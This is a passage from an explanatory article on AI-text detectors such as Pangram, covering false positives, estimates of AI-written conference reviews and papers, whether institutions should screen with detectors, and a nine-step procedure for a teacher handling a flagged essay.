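A false positive involving the science writer Janelle Shane is easier to verify because the flagged passage came from her 2019 book. In late 2022, a detector gave the passage a 98.7% probability of being AI-generated. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, told NPR that text from a language model's training data is unusually predictable to that model, which could account for the score. That would not explain a flag on an unpublished sample like McGraw's.

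The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, has compared the atmosphere around detectors to "witch hunts", but it also recognises that undetected AI work can damage readers' trust. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, suggests a way to limit the harm: "Submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation." A magazine can turn down a story for any reason, and the writer can send it elsewhere. Schools don't have that option, because a finding of misconduct is itself an accusation.

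### Estimates for whole collections

Pangram estimated that 21% of the ICLR 2026 reviews were fully AI-generated. Even if that estimate is accurate, it doesn't show which reviews AI wrote, so it isn't enough reason for an editor to distrust a particular review.

The total is also uncertain because it depends on the mixture of reviews. Suppose AI wrote up the reviewer's own points in 10% of reviews and polished the reviewer's draft in another 30%. At the rates that Rounak Saha and colleagues measured, Pangram would label 92.6% of the first group and 3.1% of the second "AI". These would make up about 10 of the 21 percentage points, leaving about 11% of reviews as fully AI-generated. With a different mixture, 21% could be about right.

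Figures for a whole collection are better for showing change. With the usual windows, Pangram flagged at least half of the text in 28.5% of the NeurIPS position papers from 2025 and 70.5% of those from 2026. Detector errors alone seem unlikely to explain such a jump in a year. *An analysis of AI-generated content* applied the NeurIPS method to another set of submissions and found that single-author papers had higher scores than average.

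A figure like this can supply at most a starting probability, such as the 20% in the outline example. That probability is the same for everyone in the collection, including those who never used AI. Treating an author as more suspect for working alone would punish that author for what other people did.

### Whether to use a detector at all

One reason to screen with detectors is volume. *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice as many by February 2023, when it had to close submissions temporarily. A detector can sort that many in minutes, and the best ones rarely miss unedited AI text. They can also catch some edited text. NPR describes a June 2026 study in which Pangram detected AI use in 37 of 40 papers that people had rewritten from AI drafts. Another reason is that teachers without detectors would still have suspicions and would rely on their own impressions.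 Russell and colleagues tested inexperienced readers, who flagged about half of the human-written articles as AI-generated.

Jabarian and Imas propose a policy cap, in which an institution decides the largest false positive rate it can accept, then adjusts each detector's threshold to stay within it on relevant texts. In their test, only Pangram could meet a strict cap of 0.5% without missing many more AI texts. They suggest a strict cap for schools, partly because it would make detectors unlikely to flag essays corrected with tools like Grammarly. But if a school measures the false positive rate only on unaided essays, the cap may not protect students who polish their work. Karr and colleagues' rates would satisfy any cap measured that way and still produce 193 wrong flags in the class of 1,000 essays.

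When a detector is used for screening, a flag leads only to a closer look. ICLR 2026 used detectors this way, passing flagged reviews to senior members of the programme committee. Rounak Saha and colleagues report that conferences usually act only once they have verifiable evidence, such as a reference to a paper that doesn't exist.

Opponents can reply that the closer look won't be neutral. Somebody who has just seen "100% AI" may read an ordinary phrase as evidence of AI use, and only the flagged writers have to account for themselves. Screening can also do the most harm to people who polish their work openly. Karr and colleagues found that raising the threshold made little difference to Pangram's results, and they call for schools to treat scores as weak evidence and never rely on them alone. Because detector errors are widely known, people who did break the rule can also blame the detector.

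Screening seems defensible where the rule is about wording, the detector has done well in a local test, and an honest writer can answer a query without much trouble. A magazine checking for unedited AI-generated stories could meet those conditions. Where the rule is about ideas, a prose detector helps so little that a school would do better to spend the money on talking to students.

### Steps for one disputed text

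Suppose Pangram has labeled an essay "AI" at a school that allows polishing. The teacher could proceed in this order:

1. Write down the rule as it stood when the student got the assignment, and what the student may have done to break it. "Used AI" is too vague if the rule permits some uses. "Had AI write the argument in the second half" is specific enough to investigate.
2. Decide whether a detector could provide evidence of that. If the suspicion is about ideas, set the prose score aside.
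3. Check the score itself. Record the detector's version, the date and the exact label, and make sure that the essay is long enough and of a kind the detector can handle. Quotations, reference lists and template text can all mislead it.
4. Find out how often students who followed the rule get the same result, using the local test. If the school hasn't run one, the flag is a reason to ask a question and nothing more.
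5. Look for things that anyone can verify, such as invented sources or a chatbot's reply left in the text. An invented source is a fault in the essay whoever wrote it, so the teacher can deal with it without proving AI use.
6. Ask the student how the essay came about, before making any accusation. Invite drafts, notes or chat logs, but don't count their absence as guilt. Then ask about particular claims in the essay and why they are there.
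7. For each piece of evidence, consider how likely it would be if the student had followed the rule. A paragraph that appeared all at once may have come from another file. Twenty flagged windows, or two detectors that agree, may amount to one mistake repeated.
8. Give the decision to somebody who didn't raise the suspicion, and require stronger evidence for a heavier penalty. No score should be enough for a penalty by itself.
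9. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, record no violation and mark the essay on its merits. If it does, give the student the reasons in writing, including the error rates, and a chance to appeal.
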